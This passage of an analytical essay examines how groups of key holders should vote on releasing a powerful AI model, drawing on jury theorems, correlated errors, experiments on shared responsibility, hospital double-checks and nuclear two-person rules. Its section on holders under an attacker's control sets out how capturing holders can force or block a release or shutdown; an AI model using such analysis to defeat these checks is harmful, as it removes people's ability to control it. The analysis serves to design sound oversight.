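The strong results for majority voting are an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version, in which a group votes by majority on a question with one correct answer. If all members have the same chance of being right, above 50%, and their errors are independent, a larger odd-numbered group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. If each holder is right 84.1% of the time, a majority vote is right 93.2% of the time with three holders, 96.9% with five and 99.3% with nine.

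Independence is the least realistic of these conditions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". Secret ballots don't guarantee it, because people who never influence one another may still have read the same misleading report. Suppose all five holders rely on a faulty test that makes a harmful model look safe, and each has a 70% chance of approving its release. A 3-of-5 vote then approves the release 84% of the time, which is worse than letting one holder decide alone.

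Treating the shared report as given doesn't rescue the theorem. Once all the holders have the same report, their remaining errors may well be independent. But each holder must also be more often right than wrong given that particular report, and they aren't when the report is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between independence and competence, since whatever makes one condition plausible tends to undermine the other.

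Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a weaker theorem that avoids the problem. They assume that shared evidence of any given strength is at least as likely to point voters toward the right answer as toward the wrong one. Larger groups are then still right more often than smaller ones, but instead of approaching certainty, even a very large group is right only about as often as its evidence points the right way. Holders who all rely on the same test report would therefore gain more from commissioning a second, independent test than from admitting ten more members.

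Discussion before the vote makes the holders' errors more alike, but it also lets them share evidence that only one of them had. It probably usually helps, though a group can also follow a confident member into a mistake.

### Errors that holders share

A simple mixture shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose that in a fraction b of cases all the holders judge alike, so that they either all make the mistake or all avoid it, and that in the rest they err independently. The chance of a wrongful release is then

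b·p + (1 − b)·P(k, n).

With b = 0.2, the results for five holders are as follows.

| Approvals required, out of five | Harmful release goes ahead, independent errors | Harmful release goes ahead, b = 0.2 | Beneficial release blocked, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 49.4% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 17.6% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 0.28% | 3.4% | 17.6% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 3.2% | 49.4% |

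The risk under unanimity is now 3.2%, over three hundred times the risk with independent errors. Nearly all of it comes from the term b·p, which neither a higher threshold nor more holders can reduce. Raising the threshold from four to five barely lowers the risk but blocks almost half of all beneficial releases.

Unanimity is never the best choice in this example. Shared mistakes add the same risk under every rule, so unanimity still beats a 4-of-5 rule only if the cost ratio is above 149. But once the ratio passes about 24, never releasing anything is better than a 4-of-5 rule. A group worried enough about a release to want unanimity should first look for holders or tests that fail in different ways, and should not release the model if it can't find them.

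Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared errors among 28 language models. The models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject items such as factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems and short programs. The correlation between openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6, where 0 means independent judgement and 1 means identical judgement. When one model answered the same question several times, the median correlation was 1.00, so asking it again added almost no information.

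Li and Hai use a smoother model than the simple mixture, in which the whole committee shares part of every error. If five holders with p = 15.9% had a correlation of 0.6, a majority would approve a harmful release about 12% of the time and a unanimous group about 2.4%. Even with infinitely many holders, a majority would approve it 9.8% of the time. The measurements come from language models on benchmark questions, so the figure for universities or governments could be quite different. They apply more directly if the holders all rely on AI models to evaluate the release.

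In the same experiment, choosing a threshold based on the loss from each of the two mistakes reduced the committees' average loss from 60.25 under a simple majority to 52.50, even when the choice wrongly assumed independence. Allowing for correlation as well changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, but only reduced the average loss further to 50.77. Most of the gain came from considering the loss from each mistake, which suggests starting there when choosing a threshold.

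Holders can check their voting record for shared errors. Five independent holders who are each right 84.1% of the time should all agree in only about 42% of cases. If they almost always agree, they may be sharing errors, or they may have had only easy cases. Disagreement is often a healthy sign. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, even though at least two advisers are on each side in about 61% of cases.

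### Voting as though everyone else were right

The analysis so far has assumed that each holder votes according to its own judgement. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that voting this way may not be rational under a unanimity rule, even when all the voters want the right result.

Suppose each of the five holders runs a private test that is right 84.1% of the time, harmful and beneficial releases are equally common, and approving a harmful release is as bad as blocking a beneficial one. A holder's vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome, only if the other four approve. If those four vote according to their tests, all four tests came out well. Even if the holder's own test came out badly, four good results against one bad one make the release 149 times as likely to be beneficial as harmful. The holder should therefore ignore its own test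 and approve.

But if everyone reasons this way, an approval no longer shows that a test went well. Feddersen and Pesendorfer looked for a stable outcome, in which nobody gains by changing strategy. In this example, that means holders with a bad result approve 54% of the time. The group then approves 8.5% of harmful releases and blocks 32% of beneficial ones, compared with 3.1% each for an honest 3-of-5 vote. As more holders are added, the error rate under a majority rule falls towards zero, but the wrongful release rate under unanimity rises towards 13%.

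This result arises because unanimity is too strict when the two mistakes are equally bad, not because strict thresholds are wrong in themselves. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a pivotal holder knows that the others are split two against two, so it should follow its own test. Honest voting is also stable under a 4-of-5 rule if the cost ratio is between 5.3 and 149, and under unanimity if it is between 149 and about 4,200. These are exactly the ranges in which each rule is best.

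The calculation also assumes that holders can't talk before they vote and that a failed vote is final. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) defends unanimity by including communication among jurors and the possibility of a mistrial, as in real trials. Holders of an AI model could similarly share all test results before voting and treat a failed vote as a reason for more testing. Holders who do both have much less reason to vote against their own evidence.

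People may also vote honestly because they value honesty. That is a convincing reply for national elections, where one vote almost never matters. With five holders and a majority rule, each vote decides the outcome about 11% of the time, so the temptation to vote otherwise is greater. Laboratory experiments can test whether people reason this way.

### Holders under an attacker's control

The same arithmetic applies if someone steals a key share or pressures its holder. An attacker who controls c of the n holders needs only k − c approvals from the remaining n − c. Under a 3-of-5 rule, controlling one holder raises the chance of a wrongful release from 3.1% to 12.1%, and controlling two raises it to 40%. An attacker who controls three can release the model without the other two. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the chance is 1.4% with one controlled holder and 6.8% with two.

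An attacker may also want to prevent a decision, such as a shutdown. Under unanimity, control of one holder is enough to do so.

The formula also gives the chance of capture if p is the chance that an attacker gains control of any one holder. If p is 5% and the attempts succeed or fail independently, the attacker captures a 3-of-5 group 0.12% of the time, compared with 5% for a single holder. If five holders each had a full copy, the attacker would steal at least one 23% of the time. If in a fifth of cases the holders share a weakness, so that the attacker gains control of all of them or none, the figure for the 3-of-5 group rises to about 1.1%. That is roughly nine times as high as with independent attempts, but still lower than for a single holder. Thefts from shared cryptographic accounts provide some evidence of how often real holders share such a weakness.

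The possibility of capture also changes how much a unanimous vote proves. The Sanhedrin acquitted the accused if every judge voted to convict. Dewan explains this rule as a defence against a ruler who controlled the court. Such a court would convict unanimously whether or not the accused was guilty, whereas a single dissent showed that the judges were free to disagree.

Applied to the five holders, Dewan's formula gives a surprisingly low limit of about 0.3% on the chance that someone controls the whole group. Above that limit, five approvals are weaker evidence that a release is beneficial than four approvals and one refusal. With no possibility of capture, five approvals favour the view that a release is beneficial by about 4,200 to 1, and four approvals with one refusal favour it by 149 to 1. A 1% chance of capture reduces the ratio for five approvals to 42 to 1.

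But the holders probably shouldn't copy the Sanhedrin's rule. Dewan assumes that a ruler who controls the whole court gets a unanimous verdict, and argues that other verdicts are harder to arrange. An attacker with five stolen key shares could leave one unused without losing anything, and the vote would then look like one by holders acting freely. Checking separately that each holder really approved would be more useful, whatever the count.

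## Laboratory experiments on shared decisions

The calculations so far assume that a holder misjudges a harmful release 15.9% of the time, whether it decides alone or with others. But people may be less careful when they share a decision, because they tend to feel less responsible for the outcome. This tendency is called diffusion of responsibility, and it could lead a holder to skim the test report or worry less about the harm.

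Holders would have to become much less careful to cancel the benefit of a good approval rule. If three of five holders must approve, each holder's error rate would have to rise from 15.9% to about 30% before the group released harmful models as often as a single holder deciding alone. If two holders must both agree, it would have to rise to about 40%. If any one holder can release the model, harmful release is already more likely than with a single holder, and any loss of care raises the risk further.

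Laboratory experiments give some idea of how much people's behavior changes when they share a decision. Most test whether people will do harm for money, so they are most relevant to holders who would gain from a release.

### Money against a mouse's life

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, gave 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between money and the life of a mouse. A participant could take €10, in which case the experimenters gassed a healthy young mouse, or take nothing, in which case the mouse lived. Everyone first watched a video of the killing. (These were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, so the experiment saved many of them, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

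Each of 124 participants decided alone about one mouse. The other 128 were in groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. If even one member took the money, all eight mice died. Members chose at the same time, without knowing the others' choices, and only those who chose the money received it.

Every group's mice died, and 58.6% of group members took the money, compared with 46.0% of people who decided alone. If groups made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04).

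Most of the extra deaths came from the rule that one person taking the money was enough to kill the group's mice, rather than from people behaving differently in groups. If eight people each take the money 46.0% of the time, the chance that all eight refuse is 0.7%, so nearly every group would have lost its mice even if being in a group had not changed anyone's choice.

The change in behaviour still matters, because it could also occur under better rules. Suppose sharing control raised each holder's error rate in the same proportion, from 15.9% to about 20%. Five holders under an any-one rule would then release a harmful model 68% of the time instead of 57.8%. Under a 3-of-5 rule, they would release it 6% of the time instead of 3.1%, which is nearly double but still well below the 15.9% for a single holder.

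To find out why people took the money more often in groups, Falk and colleagues also asked each member how likely it was that the other seven had all spared the mice, the only case in which the member's own choice would decide whether the mice died. Members who thought this more likely took the money less often, with a rank correlation of −0.54 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). If somebody else is going to kill the mice anyway, refusing costs €10 and saves no mice. A model holder who justifies release by saying that rivals will soon have an equivalent model is making the same argument.

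The experimenters then repeated the study with a different moral choice, in which participants could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In the groups of eight, one member choosing to keep the money was enough to cancel the group's €120 donation. When deciding alone, 39.7% of participants kept the money, compared with 58.3% in groups, and every group lost its donation.

Participants then had an unexpected second round. Those in groups had learned what happened to their donation, and the share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, compared with less than one point among those deciding alone. Group members had greatly overestimated their influence in the first round, when their chance of being pivotal was about 0.2%, and experience partly corrected the mistake. That overestimate had apparently stopped some of them from keeping the money earlier. Holders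 who have seen one member act alone might likewise show less restraint the next time.

On average, 87 people with nothing at stake made guesses similar to the participants'. This counts against the explanation that people who wanted the money excused taking it by persuading themselves that others would take it. But selfish people may simply assume others are like themselves, which would produce the same correlation without the belief causing the choice.

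In another version, members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Once someone had destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who followed took the money. They are hard to blame, as four universities would be if they published a model that a fifth had already put online. In the simultaneous version, though, people gave up on the donation because they guessed that someone else would destroy it.

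In the mouse groups, 17.9% of those who were certain their choice made no difference still turned down the money. Their refusal saved nothing under a rule that let any one member cause the harm, but a single person like this could stop it where every holder has a veto.

### When both people must agree

Many organisations require at least two people to approve a sensitive decision. This rule, called the four-eyes principle, is often recommended as a way to reduce corruption. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it with 192 participants in Munich and found that it made corruption more common.

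In each round, a briber could send an official up to 12 units of experimental money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could return the favour or keep the bribe and do nothing. Returning the favour cost the official 4 units, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to Doctors without Borders, which stood in for the public. The same people played together for ten rounds, and the experimenters never mentioned bribery in the instructions.

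Some bribers faced two officials who had to decide together. They voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's vote and voted again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange typed messages for a minute. If one still refused, the corrupt deal failed, so each official had a veto.

With one official, 25% of possible deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each had the same incentives as a single official, and 42% when they split the bribe. If two officials each agreed 25% of the time and decided independently, both would agree only about 6% of the time. Even if they always thought alike, the rate would be no higher than 25%.

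The voting records show that the increase came from rounds in which the two officials disagreed at first. With equal incentives, both officials favoured the corrupt deal at the first vote in 24% of rounds, about the same as the success rate with one official. They disagreed at first in another 32% of rounds. The official who opposed the deal could have vetoed it in each of these rounds, but usually gave in, and 73% of the deals went through.

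The messages help explain this. Schikora sorted them into 132 statements, and found that 12% mentioned the harm to others and 56% were about continuing the bribery. When someone did raise the harm, the conversation usually turned back to future profits, and most of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

Pairs were also more strategic than individuals. Schikora estimates that pairs returned the favour 9% of the time for a bribe of 2 units and 72% of the time for a bribe of 8 units, compared with 15% and 56% for single officials. Pairs taught the briber to pay more by turning down small bribes and rewarding large ones.

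This game rewards the briber and the officials for cooperating, because an official who takes the money and does nothing risks losing the next bribe. Holders of an AI model would be in a similar position if a company kept paying them to approve new uses. The game is less like a decision about a single irreversible release, because the holders would have no later payments to protect.

Other bribery experiments give mixed results on whether adding a second person reduces corruption. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the four-eyes principle to the briber instead of the official. They found no effect in a single round and fewer bribes when the game was repeated. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, found that groups were more corrupt than individuals as both bribers and officials, in China and in Germany,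 except that German women were less corrupt in groups. The data set, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students. The effect of a second person seems to depend a good deal on the details of the game, and not just on whether that person joins the briber or the official.

The experiment in *Partners in Crime* (Behnk, Hao and Reuben, 2017) more closely resembles two people holding shares of one key. A receiver had to pick one of ten options, guided only by a message. The message could point to an option that paid everybody €10, or to one that paid the receiver €3 and usually paid the senders more. In one version, a single sender chose the message. In another, two senders who could not communicate each chose a message, and the harmful one was sent only if both chose it.

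Behnk and colleagues measured how much extra money each sender required before choosing the harmful message. The average was €1.40 lower with two senders than with one, a large drop relative to the overall average of €3.28. After sending the harmful message, senders in pairs rated their guilt at 2.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for single senders. Even the receivers tended to find the harmful message more acceptable when it came from two people. The senders had not talked to each other, so persuasion can't explain these differences.

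Yet only 11 of 38 pairs sent a harmful message, compared with 17 of 39 single senders. A gap of this size could easily be chance, and the pay also differed, because a choice that paid one member of a pair well paid the other little. Still, a lower rate among pairs is what we would expect, because each person became more willing to do harm, but not by enough to outweigh the need for two people to agree.

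The second sender also had to have a say in the message for the required payment to fall. In another version, the second person received the same money but had no influence over the message. In sessions where the harmful message was also a lie, the deciding sender then required €3.95 on average, compared with €3.43 for someone acting alone and €2.10 for senders in pairs. This suggests that adding an observer without a vote would not make the voting holders feel less responsible.

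Verbel (2024), in *Easier Together*, tested whether sharing a decision makes wrongdoing more likely even when people cannot believe that somebody else will do it anyway. Participants playing officials could accept a bribe that a citizen had offered or, in another game, embezzle money on their own, with the same payoffs for everybody. They were 9 percentage points more likely to accept the bribe than to embezzle. Once a citizen has offered a bribe, the official alone determines the outcome, so officials could not tell themselves that refusing was pointless. Verbel attributes the difference to a feeling of shared responsibility. The third approver under a 3-of-5 rule is in a comparable position, since two colleagues have already said yes and the release now depends on one person.

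The contrast between Schikora's officials and Behnk and colleagues' senders suggests that discussion can help or harm a shared decision. Talking lets holders share evidence when they are honestly trying to work out whether a model is safe, but it can wear down an objector when they all stand to gain from releasing it. A group could collect written votes before any discussion and let an initial refusal stand until new evidence appears. If Schikora's officials had voted the same way under that rule, about 24% of deals would have succeeded instead of 47%.

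### Leaving it to someone else

People are less likely to help a stranger in trouble when others are present. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, a term that dates back to 1968 work by John Darley and Bibb Latané. In *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, Campos-Mercade (2020) reports that a 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues found the effect in 70% of studies.

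But the victim needs only one person to help. Campos-Mercade re-analysed 80 of the studies on this basis and found that the victim was more likely to get help from a group in 48 of them, and from a lone bystander in 32. So even where each person is less likely to step in, having more people around often makes up for it.

If nobody acts, an injured stranger goes without help, but a model that needs three of five key holders to unlock it stays locked. A key holder who leaves the decision to others is therefore more likely to block a good release than to cause a bad one. The bystander effect becomes dangerous when someone has to act to prevent harm, for example by pausing a faulty model or reporting a misleading test. It is also dangerous under a consensus rule, where silence counts as approval.

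Campos-Mercade studied this problem with 378 participants in Hamburg. One, two or three people had €10 each, and another person had nothing. Anyone with money could pay €3 to make sure the person with nothing received €5, and further payments added nothing. Over the whole experiment, people paid 56% of the time when alone, 43% in pairs and 36% in threes. At those rates, the recipient would get the money 56% of the time when one person could pay, 68% when two could and 74% when three could.

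The result was different for groups of conscientious people. Campos-Mercade put participants who had paid when alone into new pools of six. Some learned that most of their pool had also paid, and others that most had not. The table shows how often these participants paid.

| Number of people able to pay | Most others in the pool had paid | Most others had not paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 85% | about 85% |
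| 2 | 52% | 69% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |

People did less when they expected others to be generous. If two people each pay 52% of the time, at least one of them pays 77% of the time, and if three people each pay 40% of the time, at least one pays 78% of the time. Both rates are lower than the 85% for one person who knows that nobody else can help. In a later stage of the experiment, groups did worse than individuals only when at least about five in six people in the pool would pay when alone.

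The bystander studies had a similar tipping point at about 80%. But Campos-Mercade warns that random variation in how often lone bystanders help would produce some of this pattern by itself.

Conscientious holders who trust one another could therefore be slow to pause a faulty model, particularly if whoever pauses it loses revenue or takes the blame for a false alarm. In the earlier example, a single holder recognises a serious fault 84.1% of the time. If any of five holders can stop the model, the group is more likely to stop it than a single holder unless each one's chance of acting falls below 31%. The Hamburg participants' rate of acting fell to 40% in groups of only three, so a rate below 31% in a group of five is plausible. One remedy would be to keep a named holder on duty at all times, while leaving the others free to pause the model too.

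### Testing jury rules

The theory of pivotal voting predicts that under a unanimity rule, some people will vote against their own evidence, causing juries to convict more innocent defendants. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested this with groups of three and six people, who needed either a majority or a unanimous vote to convict. Some groups could discuss the case first. A conviction corresponds to a release by the holders of a model, since both need enough votes in favour.

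The prediction about individuals was roughly right. Under unanimity, many participants voted to convict even though their private evidence pointed to innocence. But the prediction about juries was wrong. A working-paper version of *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) reports that groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

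They explain both results with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. The theoretical result is sensitive to how people vote. In the earlier example of five holders under unanimity, holders with a bad test result would in theory approve the release 54% of the time, and the group would then approve 8.5% of harmful releases. If those holders approved only 40% of the time, the group would approve 3.0% of harmful releases, about the same as with an honest majority vote. So people may vote against their test results under unanimity, but too rarely to make it the riskier rule.

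*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared juries that voted all at once with juries that voted in turn, and their behaviour differed significantly. Holders who approve a release one at a time may therefore behave differently from holders who vote simultaneously.

### Students, small stakes and no names

Nearly all of these participants were students, and they earned little, on average about €14 in Munich and €12 in Hamburg. The holders of a powerful AI model could gain or lose billions, and a mistake could kill people. It isn't clear how these higher stakes would affect their decisions, because people might take more care when the harm is larger but find better excuses when the reward is larger. The holders may also be organisations with lawyers and safety staff, who could correct one person's lapse or add pressure of their own.

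Accountability is probably the most important difference between these experiments and a real AI release. In Bonn, participants collected their money in sealed envelopes, so even the person handing it over didn't know how much they had earned. In Munich, the officials never learned each other's identities. A holder who approves an AI release, however, might have to defend the decision to a regulator or a court. If people do more harm in groups because they feel less answerable, recording who approved what should reduce the effect. That would favor a multisig, which shows who signed, over a joint signature that hides it. But none of these experiments compared named with anonymous approvers, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

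The participants in the mouse, bribery and message experiments also knew which option did harm, whereas a holder of an AI model often won't. These experiments therefore show how sharing a decision affects people's willingness to do harm, but give little evidence about whether sharing makes people worse at recognising harm. A better test would give people ambiguous safety reports and compare a single reviewer with a group under a 3-of-5 rule. Double-checking at work is closer to such a test, because nurses and other staff are trying to catch unintended errors.

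Holders may also delegate some of the work to AI agents, such as testing a model before a vote. Li and Hai found that language models' errors were strongly correlated even when the models answered separately. Agents that can see each other's work might also copy each other's mistakes.

Five holders could then receive five favourable reports that all repeat one agent's mistake. Holders who use such agents should keep them apart until every agent has submitted its report, and have people check at least some of the tests directly.

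## Field studies of two-person checks in hospitals and nuclear forces

Hospitals and nuclear forces have long required two people for tasks in which one person could do great harm. Hospitals use a second nurse to catch a colleague's honest mistakes, while nuclear forces also need the second person to stop deliberate misuse of a weapon. Shared control of an AI model faces both problems, because a holder might approve a harmful release without reading the test report properly, or might try to release the model without the others. Evidence about one problem is of little use for judging the other, since people who check a trusted colleague's work are rarely looking for deliberate misuse.

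### Nurses who check each other's doses

In many hospitals, two nurses must check a drug before a patient gets it. Either can stop the dose, so this is a unanimity rule with two holders. If each nurse missed a third of errors, independently of the other, both would miss only a ninth of them.

*Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) studied double-checking at a children's hospital in Sydney. Over 22 weeks in 2016, seven trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had a second check compared what each child received with the child's chart.

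Hospital policy required two nurses to double-check 3,563 of the doses without sharing what they expected to find. Nurses double-checked 93.5% of these doses, but did so independently for only 36 (1.0%). In the other double-checks, one nurse primed the other, for example by naming the drug before the colleague had looked at it.

| Type of dose | Number of doses | Doses with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
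| Check required, two nurses checked | 3,332 | 40.5% |
| Check required, second check missing or incomplete | 231 | 42.4% |
| Check optional, two nurses checked | 416 | 26.2% |
| Check optional, one nurse checked | 1,161 | 33.7% |

(The error rates look alarming because the definition was broad. It included any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing. About 11% of the doses in the first row had an error that could have done moderate or serious harm.)

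Where policy required a double-check, Westbrook and colleagues estimated that the odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses did one, after adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and wards. The data were consistent with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. With only 231 doses in the comparison group, the study can't rule out a moderate benefit. It also can't show whether independent checks work, because nurses hardly ever did them.

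Where the check was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses did one. They may have asked for help when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful. But they were also less likely to double-check while juggling several tasks, so some of the difference may come from calmer working conditions.

The 1.0% figure is probably the most worrying one for the holders of an AI model. The hospital had a detailed policy, a flow chart and observers standing beside the nurses, yet pairs of nurses still did one check together instead of two independent checks. The hospital's records would have shown two signatures either way. Similarly, a group that requires three approvals can't tell from the signatures whether the three people judged independently.

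Nurses do these checks many times a day, and each takes the second nurse about six minutes. A decision to publish a model's weights would be much rarer and would get more attention. Holders who must approve every new use of a model in a secure enclave are more like the nurses, since their approvals could easily become routine too.

### Whether an independent check catches more

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors*, searched for all relevant quantitative studies up to October 2018. They found 13 and rated only three as good. None measured harm to patients. In the studies of adults, nurses did the required check for 52% to 97% of doses. Only three studies reported whether checks were independent or primed, and none compared error rates between the two types.

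One of the good studies covered 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double-check. Another reported only how often nurses did the checks. In the third, an experiment, 43 pairs of nurses cared for a simulated patient. When the dose was wrong, 33% of pairs assigned to double-check noticed, compared with 9% of those assigned to single-check. When the drug was wrong, the figures were 100% and 54%. The differences are large, but the groups were small and handled different drugs, one of which may make nurses more careful.

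A larger trial from 1992 alternated single and double checks on three geriatric wards. Over about 129,000 doses, the recorded error rate was 2.98 per thousand with one nurse and 2.12 with two. Koyama and colleagues rated its quality only fair, partly because it relied on charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to say whether double-checking reduces errors.

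The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organisation that has long recommended independent checks, disagreed. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, it argues that all seven studies that tested effectiveness found fewer errors with a second check. This overstates the evidence, because in one of the seven, a study of twelve rural hospitals, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient despite double checks, compared with 16 of 23 under single checks. Those numbers are too small to show that double-checking is ineffective, but they don't support it either.

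The institute's other objection is stronger. The institute recommends a few independent checks on the most dangerous drugs, but most of the studies tested checks on every drug, with little control over how nurses did them, so poor results from hurried, primed checks don't refute its advice.

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) describes a more recent trial in which her team tested independent checks directly by planting errors in simulated drug rounds. The 82 nurses, from two children's hospitals, sometimes checked alone and sometimes in pairs that had to check independently. The last column below shows what pairs would have caught if both nurses had been as careful as when alone and had missed errors independently of each other.

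| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught by a pair | Expected from two fully independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Independent checks catch errors, but the nurses overall got only about half of the possible gain. Experienced nurses got most of it, while less experienced nurses got none. The apparent drop from 73.0% to 67.0% among the less experienced nurses could easily be due to chance.

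Westbrook blames social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task, which resembles the diffusion of responsibility in laboratory experiments. She writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. That figure seems to describe each nurse's performance, because the pairs together caught more. A 10% drop isn't enough to explain the whole shortfall, because two nurses who each caught 60% of errors independently would still catch 84% together. Some of the planted errors were presumably hard for anyone to see.

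Assuming nurses miss errors independently, a second check would be useless only if each nurse's detection rate fell from 66% to about 42%. The trial suggests that ordinary loafing lowers detection by much less than that on average. It also suggests that an inexperienced holder may add little to a group, particularly if that holder expects the others to do the checking.

Westbrook nevertheless wants hospitals to stop requiring double-checks. She points out that nurses considered independent checks impractical on busy wards, and that the time could go to other care. She also cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk drugs and saw no rise in errors, deaths or length of stay across 4,417 children over 40 months. That study counted reported errors, so it could have missed a small change. Her argument about time is persuasive for a hospital that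 gives thousands of doses a day, but much weaker for a rare, irreversible decision, where a few more days of checking matter little compared with the possible harm.

### Why the second check fails

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, ten of which examined why nurses skip or weaken the check. The reasons included interruptions, time pressure, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the risk was low. Most of these are problems with how a hospital organises the work, which more training wouldn't fix. Holders of a model could face similar problems if a company wanted an answer by Friday and only one holder had staff who could test the model.

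Some nurses skip most of the double-check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids safely, participants completed a median of one of its seven items. Others miss errors in the steps they do check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* counted 29 errors that a double-check could still have caught, all of which reached the patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without noticing the error.

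A second person can even undo a correct judgement. In the experiment with 43 pairs, some nurses suspected an error, but their more experienced colleagues talked them out of it. Officials in Schikora's study similarly gave way to a partner who favoured the corrupt deal. Either nurse had the authority to stop the dose, but a veto helps only if its holder is willing to contradict a senior colleague. A small university might therefore be a weak check on the company that built the model.

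One remedy is to check less often but more carefully, as the Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommends. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, provides only weak evidence against this. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. If the checks explained this difference, units with no second check would probably also have reported more errors than those that checked everything, but they didn't report significantly more. Units that pay more attention to errors may also report more of them.

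### Two people for a nuclear weapon

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or the equipment that could launch one. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or forbidden step. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) explains that the rule is for situations where a single insider could cause a catastrophe. Bunn notes that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use three people instead of two.

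Requiring a second officer to be present protects against deliberate unilateral action in a way that a second signature on a form does not, because a rogue officer has to deceive, overpower or recruit that colleague. Splitting the key to an AI model among its holders gives similar protection, provided nobody can assemble a usable copy alone.

The effect of the two-person rule in nuclear forces is hard to measure. No one has detonated a nuclear weapon without authority, but these weapons also have locks and guards, and few people have wanted to misuse one. The rule may also have deterred people who never tried. Unlike the hospital studies, the nuclear record gives no count of attempts that would have succeeded if a second person had not stopped them.

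A well-known failure involved inattention instead. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota meant to load a B-52 bomber with unarmed cruise missiles for a flight to Barksdale in Louisiana. Six of the missiles carried nuclear warheads. The Air Force's investigation, which it summarised publicly that October, found that people had missed several chances to notice:

- In the storage area, the crew did not examine all the missiles before moving them.
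- The crew that towed the missiles to the aircraft did not verify what they were either.
- The control centre for munitions did not look up their status in its records.
- On the aircraft, the radar navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which happened to be the unarmed ones.

A crew at Barksdale finally noticed the warheads, roughly a day and a half after the mistake began.

The Air Force's public explanation was that crews at both bases had become lax about the handling rules. They may have stopped checking because they trusted earlier crews to have done so, which fits the sequence of events, or because the missiles in such shipments had always been unarmed. Either way, the four checks shared a cause of failure, and a fifth check of the same kind might not have helped much.

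The Defense Science Board (2007), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, investigated the systemic causes and made 16 recommendations. Larry Welch, a retired general, led its task force. He told the Senate that inspections of nuclear units had become too narrow and that "they don't really demonstrate operational readiness" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*). Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reports that a later review by the same board advised the Air Force to inspect its bomber and missile units less often. So the board wanted inspections to test more, but didn't think more inspections were always better.

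According to the Black Vault, an archive of released government documents, the board and an Air Force panel raised concerns about handling procedures but found no failures in the security of the weapons. The Minot incident is therefore evidence about inattentive approval. Nobody was trying to take a warhead, so it doesn't show that the two-person rule fails against someone who is.

But it does reveal a weakness that both problems share. The special protections for nuclear weapons apply only if people know they are handling one. Once everyone believed the missiles were unarmed, the crews treated them as ordinary cargo, without the usual nuclear guards. An AI company that requires extra approvals only for its most dangerous models has the same weakness, because if one team wrongly rates a model as low-risk, the other approvers may never hear about it.

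### The submarine B-59

The most famous case of a second officer preventing a nuclear launch is one of the least certain. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The American crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

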